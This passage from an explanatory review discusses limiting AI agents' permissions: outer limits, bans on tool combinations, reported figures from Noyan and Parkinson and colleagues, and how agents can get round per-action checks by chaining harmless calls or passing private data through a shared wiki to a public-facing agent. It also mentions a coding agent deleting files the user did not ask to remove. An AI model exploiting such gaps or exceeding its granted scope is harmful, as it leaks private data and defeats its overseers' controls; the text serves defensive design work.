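An outer limit should usually be easier to predict than a list of steps. The developer who wants the open issues summarised hasn't read them and so doesn't know which pull requests they mention, but does know from the goal alone that the summary won't require deleting a repository.

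The same limit can also cover many tasks, so it is worth more thought than the scope for a single bug fix. Few people would spend an hour on that scope, but an hour spent on a limit that applies to 200 tasks is 18 seconds per task.

Mistakes in the starting list also matter less if the agent can get a missing permission quickly. The earlier threshold rule then implies that the owner should start the agent with only the permissions it will probably need.

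However, an outer limit is often easy to write because it excludes little. The envelope in the example from Parkinson and colleagues covers the code in all 50 repositories, so it is very unlikely to leave out one the agent needs. But it also lets an agent meant to summarise issues request the developer's private code.

Noyan found that an outer limit alone, a maximum set of permissions for each department, removed 27.9% of total permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a model's prediction of what each task needed raised this to 84.4%. The higher figure overstates the benefit because it includes needed permissions that the model wrongly removed. Still, most of the reduction came from predicting each task's needs, which is harder than setting a limit for a department.

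Forbidden combinations are difficult to list one by one because a set of 40 tools contains 9,880 groups of three, too many for anyone to review. Parkinson and colleagues instead label each tool for the three dangerous properties, which takes only 120 yes-or-no judgements. Those judgements don't depend on the task, so correcting one fixes it for every later task. But if somebody overlooks a tool's ability to send data out, the ceiling will allow the combination it is supposed to prevent.

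Prohibitions can also be too broad. Noyan derived forbidden combinations of permissions from a company's written policy and applied them before the work started, without predicting what each task needed. These rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments' maximum sets, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A task may need both the customer database and outside email without sending any customer's data to anyone, and a rule based only on the list of permissions can't distinguish it from a task that does send the data. Noyan concludes that such rules have to be applied during the work and use more specific permissions.

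Bans on single destructive operations are probably the easiest limits to get right, and bans on combinations of operations are harder. Writing PORTICO's list of everything an agent may ask for is closer to the original problem of predicting the steps, although whoever writes it doesn't have to predict which steps the agent will take. None of these studies asked the same people to write both limits and step-by-step lists for the same unfamiliar tasks, so the case for limits rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

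### When every step is permitted

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each within the limits. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. Agents can also combine their permissions by passing information to each other.

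The ceiling in elastic least privilege covers an agent and any subagents it creates, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it can't track data passed to an unrelated agent. For example, one agent might read private code and write notes on an internal wiki that nobody has labelled as sensitive, while another reads the wiki and answers questions from the public. Neither agent breaks the ceiling, but together they can read untrusted text, reach private information and publish it.

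Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, either by writing something the others can read or by communicating with them directly. If a connection's possible reach exceeds a level the company has chosen, the company should assess the agents' permissions together. Parisel does not test this proposal in an experiment. Because the map shows possible influence rather than what agents actually do, it could flag many harmless connections.

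Checks on individual actions have a similar weakness. *Mind the GAP* (2026), whose own rules judge each tool call separately, cites earlier research in which attacks made up of individually harmless calls succeeded over 90% of the time. ConLeash handles some of these cases by tracking sensitive data across actions. If an agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, ConLeash still treats the archive as private.

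A single permission can be enough to cause harm, even without an attacker. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, distinguishes deleting the temporary files a user asked an agent to remove from deleting unrelated files in the same folder. An agent with permission to delete files in that folder can do either. Banning deletion would make the task impossible, and the user may not know which files to name in a narrower permission, as with the request to delete "the old branch".

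The budget in elastic least privilege doesn't solve this problem either, because it limits how long an agent holds a permission, and a deletion or leak can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners forbid actions whose misuse can't be undone or approve each one separately.
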